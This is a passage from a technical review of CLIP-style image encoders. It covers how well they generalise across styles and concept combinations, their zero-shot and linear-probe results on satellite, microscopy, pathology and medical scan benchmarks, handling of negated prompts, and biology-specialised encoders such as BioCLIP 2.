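Adding other styles raised accuracy by 9 to 11 points, even when the model had never seen a DomainNet sketch. Surprisingly, adding sketches of the first group left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label describes. If every sketch in training shows one of the first group's classes, being a sketch becomes evidence for those classes, which are also possible answers in the test. When they instead used sketches of objects that were not possible answers, accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points.

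They conclude that diversity of styles is a prerequisite for this kind of generalisation, but their table suggests a slightly weaker conclusion. Photographs plus sketches of unrelated objects, with no other styles, got 27.1 per cent, almost as much as the 30.1 per cent from all the other styles without sketches. Diversity clearly helps, but so does adding a single suitable style to the photographs.

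None of the methods worked for doodles. A model trained on many styles, and on doodles from the first group of classes, recognised 50.7 per cent of doodles from that group and 1.7 per cent from the other. Rewriting the captions to leave out the style brought the embeddings of doodles closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7 per cent. In a trace of which parts of the network each style used, doodles shared fewer internal features and neurons with the other styles. CLIP seems to have learned doodles as a separate subject, so its knowledge of photographs didn't help.

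These results may also explain the mild losses in the 2023 pruning experiment. CLIP was still trained on plenty of sketches of other things, as well as photographs of the pruned subjects, and could combine the two. The base sets were small, about 0.5 to 10 million pairs, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how a full-size CLIP would behave.

### Combinations of concepts

Images from specialised domains rarely show a single object, so it matters whether CLIP can handle known objects in unfamiliar combinations. The two papers that studied this in 2025 report somewhat conflicting results.

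Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, used the same counting method as Udandarao and colleagues, and three of the five authors had worked on that paper, so this is a follow-up more than an independent replication. They selected test pictures whose objects each occurred in the pretraining set but never all in the same pair. They summarised the frequencies $f(o)$ of the $n$ objects in a picture by the geometric mean:

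$$f_{\text{avg}}=\Big(\prod_{o} f(o)\Big)^{1/n}$$

A rare object lowers $f_{\text{avg}}$ sharply because it is a geometric mean: an object with a million pairs and one with a hundred average 10,000. CLIP found the right picture for a caption about as often for new combinations as for familiar ones, and its success rose steadily with $f_{\text{avg}}$, following a log-linear trend. The trend flattened for the best models as they approached a perfect score, since they could not exceed it.

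Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, are from a separate group and found that company does matter. For every two words in LAION-400M's captions, they computed the pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{pmi}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

which is high if the words occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They then generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with an accessory. CLIP's accuracy at naming the object was 14 points lower for the least associated 5 per cent of pairs than for the most associated 5 per cent. A much larger model narrowed this only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

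An image generator might draw unlikely pairs badly, which would exaggerate the effect. So Qu and Xie also pasted a small picture of an accessory into real ImageNet photographs and found a gap of 10 points. They saw the same pattern in LLaVA, a multimodal language model that uses CLIP to encode images.

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Wiedemer and colleagues mainly checked whether the right answer was in the top ten, while Qu and Xie required it to be first. An odd accessory could push the right answer from first to third without lowering the top-ten score. Nobody ran these tests on medical images, but it would be risky to assume that CLIP recognises a common finding equally well next to an unusual device.

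### What carries over to medical and scientific images

Of the 17 classification sets in Udandarao and colleagues' study, only EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, comes from a specialised domain. None of the others is medical; they cover pets, flowers, food, cars, aircraft, textures, scenes and similar subjects.

Even for EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, concept frequency probably measures the wrong thing. One EuroSAT class is pasture land, which the description for RAM++ defines as open land covered with grass or similar plants and suitable for grazing. An ordinary photograph of a field with cows fits that description, so it raises the count for "pasture land" without showing CLIP what a pasture looks like from orbit. A count for "pneumonia" could similarly include stock photographs of people coughing. For a specialised domain, it is more useful to count the image-caption pairs that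 show the concept in the relevant kind of image and name it in the caption, but that number is harder to obtain.

The style experiments bear more directly on expert images, because they change the kind of picture and keep the subject. But a sketch of a dog keeps the dog's outline, which a model trained on photographs of dogs can use to recognise it. Fluid around a lung on a radiograph doesn't resemble anything in an ordinary photograph. CLIP therefore seems likely to transfer even less from web photographs to radiographs than to sketches, and to handle radiographs more as it handles doodles. This is an extrapolation that the experiments above don't test. CLIP might also learn a shortcut like the one Kempf and colleagues found. If the radiographs in a pretraining set mostly come with captions about a few common diseases, the model may treat the fact that an image is a radiograph as evidence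 for those diseases.

These accuracies are also almost all zero-shot, and rare concepts have rare names, so some of the errors may come from the text encoder.

If the log-linear trend holds for expert images, going from 10 pairs to 10,000 should improve performance as much as going from a million to a billion. A hospital or laboratory could manage the smaller increase. Experiments that add specialised images give this some support, with complications.

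*BIOMEDICA* (2025) continued CLIP's pretraining on figures and captions from biomedical papers and compared three ways of choosing the data. One used everything, one balanced the topics, and one dropped over-represented material such as plots and tables, which left clinical images and microscopy as 48 per cent of the mixture. At classifying biomedical images, the model trained on the filtered data beat the balanced version 80 per cent of the time and the full-dataset version 90 per cent of the time. The filter suited these tests, though, and a test on plots might have ranked the three differently.

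For photographs of the back of the eye, the relevance of the training data seemed to matter much more than its size. *Scientific Domain Knowledge Improves Vision-Language Fundus Models* (2026) found that a CLIP model trained on figures from eye research had significantly better zero-shot results than BiomedCLIP, which was trained on about 200 times as many pairs from general biomedical literature. But BiomedCLIP also has a different text encoder, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

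Training CLIP on specialised images can make it worse at general tasks. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) describes a way to collect images for a chosen expert field by taking the names of things from a structured database and searching for each one. Fine-tuning a large CLIP model on these images caused a small but significant loss on some general tests. The method also needs a searchable source of images with text. Medicine has huge numbers of image-text pairs, but most are not public and ordinary search engines don't cover them.

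## Tests on medical and scientific images with text labels alone

The experiments on training data mostly used everyday objects, so the direct evidence about medical and scientific images comes from benchmarks. Many are zero-shot tests, whose scores depend on the image encoder, the text encoder and the wording of the prompts.

A score also means little without the number of classes. Random guessing among $k$ classes is right $1/k$ of the time, so 50 per cent accuracy is far above chance for 43 kinds of traffic sign but no better than chance for a yes-or-no diagnosis. If one class is much larger than the others, a model can also score well by always choosing it.

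### OpenAI's results from 2021

Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear classifier trained on the features of ResNet-50, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet. CLIP did better on 16 of the 27 datasets they used, but did badly on several that required specialised or abstract judgements. The table gives the accuracy of a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, on six of these and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

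| Dataset | Task | Classes | Random guessing (%) | Zero-shot (%) | Linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | land use from satellites | 10 | 10 | 59.9 | 98.2 |
| RESISC45 | scenes from above | 45 | 2.2 | 71.6 | 94.1 |
| PatchCamelyon | tumour in lymph node tissue | 2 | 50 | 58.8 | 85.8 |
| CLEVRCounts | number of objects in a computer-drawn scene | 8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 57.8 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 2.3 | 50.3 | 92.5 |
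| KITTI distance | distance to the nearest car | 4 | 25 | 23.1 | 64.7 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 10 | 87.2 | 99.2 |

CLIP's 71.6 per cent on RESISC45 is more than 30 times the guessing rate and looks weak only next to trained classifiers. It did much worse on PatchCamelyon, scoring 9 points above random guessing, and scored below random guessing on KITTI. The smaller ViT-B/16 got 44.0 per cent on KITTI, 21 points more than the larger model. A difference that large probably reflects where the text embeddings happened to fall more than anything CLIP had learned about distance.

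The probe helped on every dataset. It scored over 90 per cent on the satellite images and traffic signs, so the zero-shot errors there came mostly from the text side. It stayed below 65 per cent for counting and distance, which suggests that the features contain little information about number or depth, although the counting probe had only 2,000 training images. Some of the difference between the probe and zero-shot results may also come from the encoder's last step, because the probe used the 1,024 numbers that the encoder produces just before it condenses them into the 768-number embedding.

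Radford and colleagues also estimated how many labelled images per class a linear classifier needs to match zero-shot CLIP. The median across the datasets was 5.4, and the highest was 184. On EuroSAT and Flowers102 (photographs of 102 kinds of flower), a classifier trained on one labelled image per class already outperformed zero-shot CLIP.

The flower images are a useful case because they are ordinary photographs. Radford and colleagues trained two small CLIP models, one on Flickr photographs and one on an equal amount of their own web data. Zero-shot accuracy on flowers was 48.6 per cent with the Flickr data and 21.7 per cent with the web data, while the probe's accuracy was 94.4 and 89.8 per cent. The mix of training data changed how well the model could name flowers far more than how well it could tell them apart. They suspect that Flickr has more pictures of flowers, which would fit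 the trend with concept frequency.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, questions whether zero-shot accuracy is a fair test of tasks like finding tumour tissue, because hardly anyone could do that from the class names alone. In the paper's test of people on an easier task, choosing among 37 breeds of cat and dog, they averaged 54 per cent with no examples and 76 per cent after seeing one picture of each breed, while zero-shot CLIP scored 93.5 per cent. A low zero-shot score on tissue therefore doesn't show that CLIP is worse than an untrained person, but it does mean that nobody should sort slides using CLIP and a list of disease names.

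The 2021 scores are, if anything, slightly too high, because Radford and colleagues repeatedly checked results on full validation sets while developing CLIP and tailored the prompts to particular datasets.

### Traffic signs and handwritten digits

Zero-shot and probe results can differ widely, as they do on the traffic signs in GTSRB. Zero-shot CLIP classified about half of the signs correctly, one of its notable failures, but a probe on CLIP's features beat one on the best ImageNet-trained network by 14.7 points. Radford and colleagues think ImageNet's single label for all street signs may have taught that network to ignore the differences between them. Someone who ran only the zero-shot test could have rejected one of the best available encoders for this task.

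The class names are a plausible cause, because the released version of GTSRB appears to contain only class numbers, so the researchers had to supply English names themselves. They also searched CLIP's training set for copies of the test images and found none for GTSRB, so the probe's success is unlikely to come from memorised images.

The strongest CLIP model, a ViT-L/14 with larger input images, classified 88.4 per cent of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly zero-shot. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, a very simple classifier, got 92.5 per cent. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for similar images and found almost none. They concluded that CLIP does not solve the problem of models failing on unfamiliar data. It avoids the problem by training on so much data that little is unfamiliar, but MNIST shows that even a training set that large can easily lack a kind of image.

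That conclusion is fair, but the comparison favours raw pixels, because the regression learned from 60,000 labelled digits and zero-shot CLIP had none. With the same labels, a probe on CLIP's features got 99.2 per cent. A probe on the smaller ViT-B/16 did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, but that model's zero-shot accuracy was only 56.0 per cent, 31 points below the larger model's. The two encoders therefore differed much more in matching the digits to text than in separating them.

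### Fluorescence microscopy

Among recent results, MicroCLIP shows the widest gap between a specialised model and general ones. Ruan and colleagues further trained DFN2B-CLIP, a general CLIP-style model, on 2.5 million fluorescence images with captions. They compared it with general encoders on labels that combine a cell structure with a cell line, which is a population of cells that laboratories keep growing, such as HeLa. The model has to get both the structure and the cell line right.

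Four of the tests use images from the same pool of public collections as the training data, and the last two use outside collections. "Unseen" in the table means not included in MicroCLIP's microscopy training.

| Test | Classes | Random guessing (%) | OpenAI CLIP (%) | Best general encoder (%) | MicroCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| new images, familiar combinations | 59 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 98.5 |
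| unseen combinations of familiar parts | 64 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 67.7 |
| unseen cell lines | 59 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| unseen structure labels | 54 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 46.1 |
| outside collection | 13 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 22.5 | 36.5 |
| outside collection, structure only | 5 | 20 | 12.5 | 41.9 | 88.1 |

Because each label has two parts, partial knowledge earns some credit. The 64 unseen combinations involve 16 structures and 16 cell lines. Suppose a model recognised every structure but guessed the cell line. For a structure that occurs in $n$ combinations, it would be right $1/n$ of the time. Each combination has the same number of images, so the expected accuracy is

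$$\frac{1}{64}\sum_{\text{structures}} n\cdot\frac{1}{n}=\frac{16}{64}=25\%$$

OpenAI's CLIP got 5.1 per cent, so with these prompts it wasn't reliably recognising the structures either. The unseen cell lines come with 22 structure labels in 59 combinations, so a model that recognised every structure but guessed the cell line would score about 37 per cent. MicroCLIP's 34.1 per cent is close to that, which is consistent with it recognising most of the structures but rarely identifying the new cell line. Ruan and colleagues caution that a single fluorescence image may not always reveal the cell line, so the model may not be at fault.

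General encoders seem to give the same few answers to very different images. In four examples that Ruan and colleagues print from the 13-class outside collection, SigLIP labelled every image "Nucleus of MDCK", although only two showed a nucleus and none showed that cell line. OpenAI's CLIP labelled three of four other examples as nuclei and cytoplasm of the cell line A549. This happens when one text embedding lies nearer to all the images than the other text embeddings do, as in the two-dimensional example where every picture fell on the A side. Four examples per model can only illustrate this pattern.

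In the five-structure test, Ruan and colleagues flattened 160 three-dimensional images, 32 per structure, by keeping the brightest value along each line of sight. CLIP got 20 right. Random guessing would get 32 right on average, and 20 or fewer only about once in a hundred tries. An encoder that carried no information about the structures should also score near chance, so this low result hints that CLIP's embeddings do vary with the structure but lie nearer to the wrong names, which a probe could check.

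### How much of the gap is wording?

The general encoders had to match images with strings such as "a microscopy photo of Endoplasmic\_reticulum\_of\_HRCE", where HRCE is a kind of kidney cell. MicroCLIP was trained with captions in exactly this format half the time. Ruan and colleagues gave the general models a single prompt per class and did not average several phrasings. Averaging had gained Radford and colleagues 3.5 points on ImageNet.

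MicroCLIP's accuracy depended heavily on the format of its training captions. A version trained only on captions describing the biology of each structure and cell line scored 40.0 per cent on the 59 familiar combinations. Mixing in captions in the test format raised this to 97.5 per cent, although the microscopy images were the same and the biological captions already named the structure and cell line. A third version, trained only on long descriptions of each image, scored 56.5 per cent, even though those descriptions open with the same names.

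So an encoder can be trained on 2.5 million correctly named micrographs and still lose more than 40 points because the test uses a different kind of text. The captions also shape the image encoder, which may account for some of the loss. Still, the general encoders' 3 per cent scores are weak evidence that their image embeddings contain almost no information about cells.

In a second test, each model had to pick the right description for an image from 1,000 options, where random guessing is right 0.1 per cent of the time. MicroCLIP was right 61.5 per cent of the time, and no general encoder exceeded 0.7 per cent. But a typical description in that test has 225 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the standard CLIP text encoder accepts at most 77, so OpenAI's model would have processed only about the first third. Ruan and colleagues extended MicroCLIP's limit to 256. The same language model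 also wrote both the test descriptions and MicroCLIP's training descriptions, from the same instructions, so the test partly measures familiarity with that language model's style.

### Testing one's own model at home

Researchers who build a specialised encoder usually test it themselves, on data similar to its training data. This makes its advantage over CLIP look larger than it would be for a user with a different microscope. Ruan and colleagues report enough about MicroCLIP to measure this effect.

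The gap between MicroCLIP and the best general encoder on the team's own collections was 95 points for familiar combinations and 63 for unseen ones, but it was only 14 points on the 13-class outside collection. Training on all of the microscopy data instead of 25 per cent of it raised accuracy on unseen combinations from 60.4 to 67.0 per cent but lowered accuracy on the outside collection from 40.9 to 37.3 per cent.

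The starting model also matters a good deal. Ruan and colleagues also applied their microscopy training, which used two and a half million micrographs, to Meta's Perception Encoder. The original model scored 22.5 per cent on the 13-class outside collection, and the trained version of the same size scored 21.7 per cent, though it reached 98.8 per cent on familiar combinations. DFN2B-CLIP, the usual starting point, improved from 16.5 to 36.5 per cent on the same outside images.

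Specialised training did better on the five-structure test. Its images also came from outside and its class names were plain, and MicroCLIP still scored 88.1 per cent against 41.9 for Perception Encoder. Together, the outside tests suggest that microscopy training does teach an encoder to name cell structures, but that a contrast like 98 against 3 per cent greatly exaggerates the difference many laboratories would notice.

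### A small test of GPT-6

Ruan and colleagues tested whether GPT-6, a much more capable multimodal language model, could manage without specialised training. They used 60 images from their own collections, half from ten combinations in MicroCLIP's training data and half from ten absent from it, with three images per combination. For each image, GPT-6 had to choose one of ten candidate labels, so random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

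| Model | Familiar combinations | Unseen combinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 12 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 37% |
| DFN2B-CLIP | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 17% |
| MicroCLIP | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 95% |

GPT-6 was clearly better than guessing, and better than the general encoder that MicroCLIP started from. It could explain what the cytosol is, and it described the glow in one image as diffuse and finely granular. But it identified that image as the inside of the nucleus in U-2 OS cells, although the image was annotated as cytosol in SiHa cells.

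With 60 images, the 95 per cent interval for GPT-6's accuracy runs from roughly 25 to 49 per cent. GPT-6 had no example images and was told to answer even when unsure, whereas MicroCLIP had been trained on thousands of images of these structures and cell lines. Ruan and colleagues say that the test does not establish the cause of the errors. GPT-6's image encoder may have missed the pattern, or the language model may have received the pattern but failed to name it.

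### Tissue slides

Pathology has more competing specialised encoders than microscopy, so comparisons there give better evidence of how reliable specialisation is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built Patho-CLIP and tested it against OpenAI's CLIP and eight specialised encoders from other groups (*Patho-R1*, 2025). They started from OpenAI's weights and continued training on 3.5 million pathology image-text pairs, including 0.7 million from textbooks and notes. They gave all the encoders prompts such as "an H&E image of {class}" (H&E is the standard pink and purple tissue stain), with several synonyms for each class.

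| Encoder | LC-Lung | LC-Colon | WSSSLUAD | SICAPv2 | BMT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B | 54.7 | 67.8 | 81.3 | 25.7 | 31.4 | 52.2 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L | 70.3 | 70.3 | 76.3 | 15.4 | 26.3 | 51.7 |
| QuiltNet | 62.7 | 58.2 | 90.5 | 41.9 | 33.8 | 57.4 |
| CONCH | 88.9 | 97.4 | 65.1 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 67.9 |
| MUSK | 92.9 | 98.5 | 87.5 | 45.0 | 45.3 | 73.3 |
| Patho-CLIP-B | 89.9 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 75.3 |
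| Patho-CLIP-L | 93.8 | 97.5 | 95.9 | 55.1 | 38.4 | 76.1 |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent on the colon set, which has two classes, 33 per cent on the lung set, which has three, and 25 per cent on SICAPv2, a prostate cancer grading set with four. OpenAI's smaller CLIP model scored at the guessing level on SICAPv2 and the larger one scored well below it, though both did much better than guessing on the lung and colon sets. The results table in *Patho-R1* gives no class counts for WSSSLUAD and BMT, so those scores are hard to compare with guessing.

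The most informative comparison is between Patho-CLIP and OpenAI's CLIP, because they share an architecture and starting weights. Further training on pathology image-text pairs raised the average by 23 points for the smaller model and 24 for the larger one. Because this training changed both the image and text encoders, the figures do not show whether the gains came from better image embeddings or better text embeddings.

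General CLIP doesn't always score lowest. On WSSSLUAD, a lung cancer image set, the smaller OpenAI model beat CONCH by 16 points and was level with another specialised encoder, PathGen-CLIP, which got 81.1. It also beat QuiltNet on the colon images. CONCH's poor result on WSSSLUAD is strange, since it was excellent on the colon images. It may have had trouble with the class names in WSSSLUAD, but the zero-shot scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

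The BMT results show that even a specialised model can score poorly zero-shot when its image features contain most of the information needed. Patho-CLIP-L scored only 38.4 per cent, 11 points below the smaller version. A linear probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on its image features with two samples reached 73 per cent.

*Patho-R1* also contains a clear example of an encoder having an advantage on its developers' own test set. Zhang and colleagues tested how well each encoder matched images to their captions, first on the public set ARCH and then on Archive, which they had compiled from pathology texts. Each score is the average of how often the right caption ranked in the top 1, 5, 10 and 20.

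| Encoder | ARCH (%) | Archive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| CONCH | 50.7 | 0.5 |
| MUSK | 52.8 | 5.3 |
| Patho-CLIP-L | 62.3 | 21.3 |

On Archive, general CLIP beat six of the eight specialised encoders from other groups, including CONCH and MUSK, which had been 13 times better than CLIP on ARCH. This may be because textbook figures include many images other than ordinary stained slides, such as photographs of whole organs, which general CLIP handles better. Patho-CLIP did best on both sets, but its training on textbook pairs gave it an advantage on Archive that no other model had. On ARCH it led MUSK by 10 points, which is probably a fairer estimate.

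### Scans and photographs of the eye

The specialised encoders' results are less favourable on CT scans, MRI scans and photographs of the retina. In *MedP-CLIP*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 6.4 million medical images, each paired with text about marked regions in it. They tested this model and eight others on four datasets they had kept out of training.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Random guessing (%) | OpenAI CLIP (%) | BiomedCLIP (%) | MedP-CLIP (%) |
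|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-CT | COVID-19 in chest CT | 2 | 50 | 48.3 | 62.1 | 68.5 |
| ACL | ligament injury in knee MRI | 2 | 50 | 44.3 | 48.4 | 59.4 |
| ChestCT | healthy lung or one of three cancers | 4 | 25 | 26.6 | 22.2 | 33.1 |
| ACRIMA | glaucoma in retinal photographs | 2 | 50 | 57.6 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| Average | | | 43.8 | 44.2 | 47.2 | 54.4 |

General CLIP averaged 44 per cent, which was indistinguishable from guessing. MedP-CLIP, the best of the nine models, averaged 54 per cent, only about 11 points above guessing, and MedCLIP, an older medical model, averaged 39.9 per cent, which is below guessing. Without the guessing baseline, General CLIP and MedP-CLIP would both look moderately accurate, but none of these models is accurate enough for a hospital to use for diagnosis.

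General CLIP also beat MedP-CLIP on ACRIMA, but only by about 8 images out of 705, which is not evidence that it is the better model. ACRIMA has 396 images of glaucoma and 309 of healthy eyes, so a model that labelled every eye as glaucomatous would score 56.2 per cent. Six of the nine models scored between 56.0 and 57.7 per cent, most likely because they gave nearly every image the same label.

The Br35H test asks whether a brain MRI shows a tumour. Here, by contrast, general CLIP got 52.9 per cent and BiomedCLIP 92.0. BiomedCLIP, which learned from biomedical papers, was therefore excellent at one yes-or-no question about a scan and useless at another, while general CLIP was near chance on both. Brain tumours may be easier to see than torn ligaments or early glaucoma, and they may also appear more often in the figures and captions of biomedical papers.

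Peng and colleagues present their own model, MedP-CLIP, as the best on Br35H too, with 92.5 per cent, but that figure comes from a larger version that also received a point and a box marking the region of interest. The smaller MedP-CLIP got 58.6 per cent without any marking and 79.4 per cent with a box. BiomedCLIP received no markings. Whoever draws the box has already found the suspicious region, so classifying a marked scan is an easier task. MedP-CLIP is designed to use marked regions, and the comparison is a fair demonstration of that, but it isn't evidence that MedP-CLIP is the better encoder for unmarked scans.

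### "No pleural effusion"

Yes-or-no diagnoses raise a wording problem of their own, because one of the two classes is often the absence of something. Let $t_+$ be the embedding of "pleural effusion" and $t_-$ that of "no pleural effusion". Zero-shot classification of a radiograph with embedding $v$ answers "effusion" if

$$v\cdot(t_+-t_-)>0$$

If the word "no" has little effect on the text encoder's output, the embeddings of the labels with and without it are almost the same. With a cosine similarity of 0.98, for instance, their difference has a length of only $\sqrt{2-2\times0.98}=0.2$. The classification then depends on this short difference vector, which may reflect the length of the phrase as much as the fluid.

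Searching an image collection with a single prompt is even more vulnerable to this problem. If $t_-$ is nearly equal to $t_+$, both prompts return nearly the same images. If both return the same ten radiographs and eight show fluid, precision is 80 per cent for "pleural effusion" and 20 per cent for "no pleural effusion".

Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, found that a CLIP-style model from Stanford's CheXagent project handled negation poorly, even though it had trained on a large set of chest radiographs. For each of 99 prompts about pleural effusion, the model retrieved ten images from a set of 70. Half of the 70 showed fluid, so random retrieval would be right half the time. The model did worst on negated prompts and often returned images with fluid for prompts that ruled it out.

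The researchers then froze the image encoder and trained only the text encoder, on 230 radiographs. Ordinary contrastive training improved retrieval for negated prompts by about 10 per cent. A second method, adapted from earlier work on general CLIP, improved it by nearly 15 per cent. For each radiograph and its prompt, this method adds a radiograph with the opposite finding and the opposite prompt, and the loss pushes each image away from the wrong prompt. The model therefore trains on pairs of captions that differ only in whether the finding is present, which an ordinary training batch seldom contains.

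The image embeddings never changed, so all of the improvement came from the text encoder. The embeddings of radiographs with and without fluid were already far enough apart for a better text encoder to distinguish them. Both methods slightly reduced accuracy on positive prompts.

The style of the prompts also mattered. After ordinary contrastive training, the text embeddings for "effusion" and "no effusion" were separate when the prompts followed a fixed format, but still overlapped when the prompts were phrased naturally. The method with opposite pairs separated them in both cases. A benchmark that uses fixed templates could therefore miss a fault that appears when doctors write ordinary sentences.

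The study is small, covering one finding with 70 test images from the same public repository as the training images. Vu and Sheshappanavar did not test general CLIP, so it is unknown how much negation contributes to its near-chance scores on scans with yes-or-no labels. But any benchmark that words its healthy class as "no tumour" or "no effusion" runs the same risk, however good the image encoder is.

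## Comparisons of general and specialised image encoders

Scores based on text labels don't establish what the image embeddings contain. Linear probes and nearest-neighbour tests examine the embeddings more directly, and researchers have used them to compare frozen general and specialised encoders on the same labelled images. If an encoder trained on blood cells beats general CLIP in such a test, the reason may be that CLIP's pretraining contained too few blood cells, but the encoders usually differ in other ways too, such as patch size and whether they learned from text.

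### Animals, plants and fungi

The largest comparisons come from biology. In *BIOCLIP*, Stevens, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's CLIP further on 10.4 million pictures of living things from 454,000 taxa (species or broader groups). The pictures had labels instead of captions, so the team used names as the text. The longest kind of name lists every level of the biological classification, which turns the black-billed magpie into "Animalia Chordata Aves Passeriformes Corvidae Pica hudsonia". Because two species of the same genus share all of this text except the last word, the model has probably learned something useful about the genus or family even of a species that was not in its training data.

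BioCLIP beat CLIP and OpenCLIP on ten classification datasets, by an average of 17 points zero-shot and 16 points with a few labelled pictures per class. The few-shot test, which uses no text, averages the embeddings of the labelled pictures in each class and gives a new picture the class with the nearest average.

In *BIOCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 214 million pictures from 952,000 taxa and a larger encoder, ViT-L/14. They started from OpenCLIP weights trained on LAION-2B and mixed in 26 million ordinary LAION pairs to preserve the model's general knowledge. The table shows average accuracy on ten species tests, where random guessing gets 2.2%, and an average score on five tasks beyond naming species.

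| Encoder | Zero-shot | One labelled picture per class | Five labelled pictures per class | Tasks beyond species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 25.5 | 39.8 | 58.3 | 42.7 |
| SigLIP | 39.5 | 43.9 | 61.9 | 45.8 |
| DINOv2 (no text) | – | 47.3 | 61.2 | 47.3 |
| BioTrove-CLIP | 26.2 | 48.9 | 65.6 | 41.7 |
| BioCLIP | 37.6 | 50.0 | 68.5 | 49.0 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 55.6 | 64.1 | 78.3 | 57.5 |

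Gu and colleagues highlight a zero-shot gain of 30.1 points over the CLIP weights they started from. This gain includes whatever the text encoder learned about Latin names. Without text, the gain is 24.3 points with one labelled picture per class and 20.0 with five. The specialised training therefore improved the image embeddings a great deal, though by less than 30.1 points. The comparison keeps the architecture and starting weights the same, so it is much better evidence than a comparison of two unrelated models.

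The gains varied widely. With five labelled pictures per class, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 89.3 per cent on one insect dataset, but only from 48.2 to 50.5 per cent on plankton. Training data may also explain this difference, because the 214 million pictures include millions of flowering plants, insects and birds, but a dozen or fewer of some groups of microscopic organisms.

DINOv2, the general encoder trained without captions, reached 66.8 per cent on photographs from wildlife cameras, with five labelled pictures per class. This was almost level with BioCLIP 2 (67.7) and well ahead of CLIP (53.9). On the insect dataset where BioCLIP 2 got 89.3 per cent, DINOv2 got 14.7, far behind CLIP. Results on one of these datasets are therefore a poor guide to choosing a general encoder for the other.

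### Tasks beyond species

The five other tasks in Gu and colleagues' comparison cover the habitats and ecological roles of fish, 164 yes-or-no questions about wildlife photographs, animal attributes, plant diseases, and the sorting of dried plants into known and unknown species. All five use a simple method applied to frozen image embeddings.

BioTrove-CLIP, which was trained on pictures from the citizen-science site iNaturalist, scored 41.7 on average here, against 42.7 for general CLIP. It was clearly worse on fish (22.1 against 27.9) and animal attributes (45.7 against 61.6), but clearly better on plant disease (37.7 against 22.3). It also beat CLIP by 7 points on the species tests with five labelled pictures per class. Training on wildlife therefore improved species identification, the skill its labels covered, but did not improve the other skills on average.

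The smaller ViT-B/16 encoder puts BioTrove-CLIP at a disadvantage in this comparison. But BioCLIP uses the same encoder and scored 49.0, beating the larger CLIP on four of the five tasks. BioCLIP's training pictures came from several kinds of source, including laboratory photographs of insects and the Encyclopedia of Life. That variety may matter more than the number of pictures, but BioCLIP and BioTrove-CLIP differ in too many ways to be sure.

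BioCLIP 2 leads by an average of 14.8 points on these five tasks. A gap of more than 30 points on the dried plants raises that average, and that task is still about telling species apart. Averaged over the other four, the lead is 10.9 points.

### Can an encoder learn what its captions leave out?

Gu and colleagues trained on pictures whose captions named only the species. As they increased the training data from 1 million to 214 million pictures, a classifier on the embeddings became better at telling juvenile animals from adults and male birds from females. One might have expected this training to erase such differences between pictures of the same species.

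Their explanation comes from the contrastive loss. Write the embedding of a picture of species $s$ as $z=\mu_s+\delta$, where $\mu_s$ is the text embedding of the species name and $\delta$ is everything particular to this picture. With temperature $\tau$, the loss for the picture is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot\mu_s/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z\cdot\mu_k/\tau}}$$

This formula depends on the image only through the dot products of its embedding with the name embeddings, $z\cdot\mu_k$. If $\delta$ is orthogonal to every name embedding, then $\delta\cdot\mu_k=0$ and $z\cdot\mu_k=\mu_s\cdot\mu_k$, so $\delta$ has no effect on the loss and minimising the loss does not require removing it.

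For example, suppose the names of two species have the embeddings $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and that adults and juveniles of the first species have the embeddings $(1,0,0.3)$ and $(1,0,-0.3)$. Both get scores of 1 and 0 for the two names, so text cannot tell them apart, but a linear probe needs only the third number. (Scaling the embeddings to length 1 changes both in the same way.)

The argument shows that the loss tolerates within-species differences at right angles to the name embeddings, but not that training creates them. The condition is also hard to meet exactly, because BioCLIP 2 fits 952,000 names into 768 dimensions and few directions, if any, can be at right angles to all of them. Gu and colleagues' theorem handles this by weighting each name by the probability the model assigns to it, so only the plausible names constrain the difference $\delta$. They also found that within-species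 differences overlap less with between-species differences as the training data grows, but they have not proved that the differences must become easier to separate.

This is a reason, though a weak one, not to rule out an encoder for a specialised domain just because its training captions were vague. It is weak because BioCLIP 2 was trained on millions of sharp photographs in which age and sex are often easy to see, and general CLIP was trained on nothing comparable for tissue slides.

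### Blood cells, with encoders of equal size

*Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification* (Zamora, Zuniga and colleagues, 2026) compares three encoders on classifying white blood cells as leukaemic or not. Each has between 85.7 and 87.8 million parameters. DinoBloom was trained on microscope images of single blood and bone marrow cells, without text. BiomedCLIP was trained on figures and captions from biomedical papers, and CLIP on data from the web.

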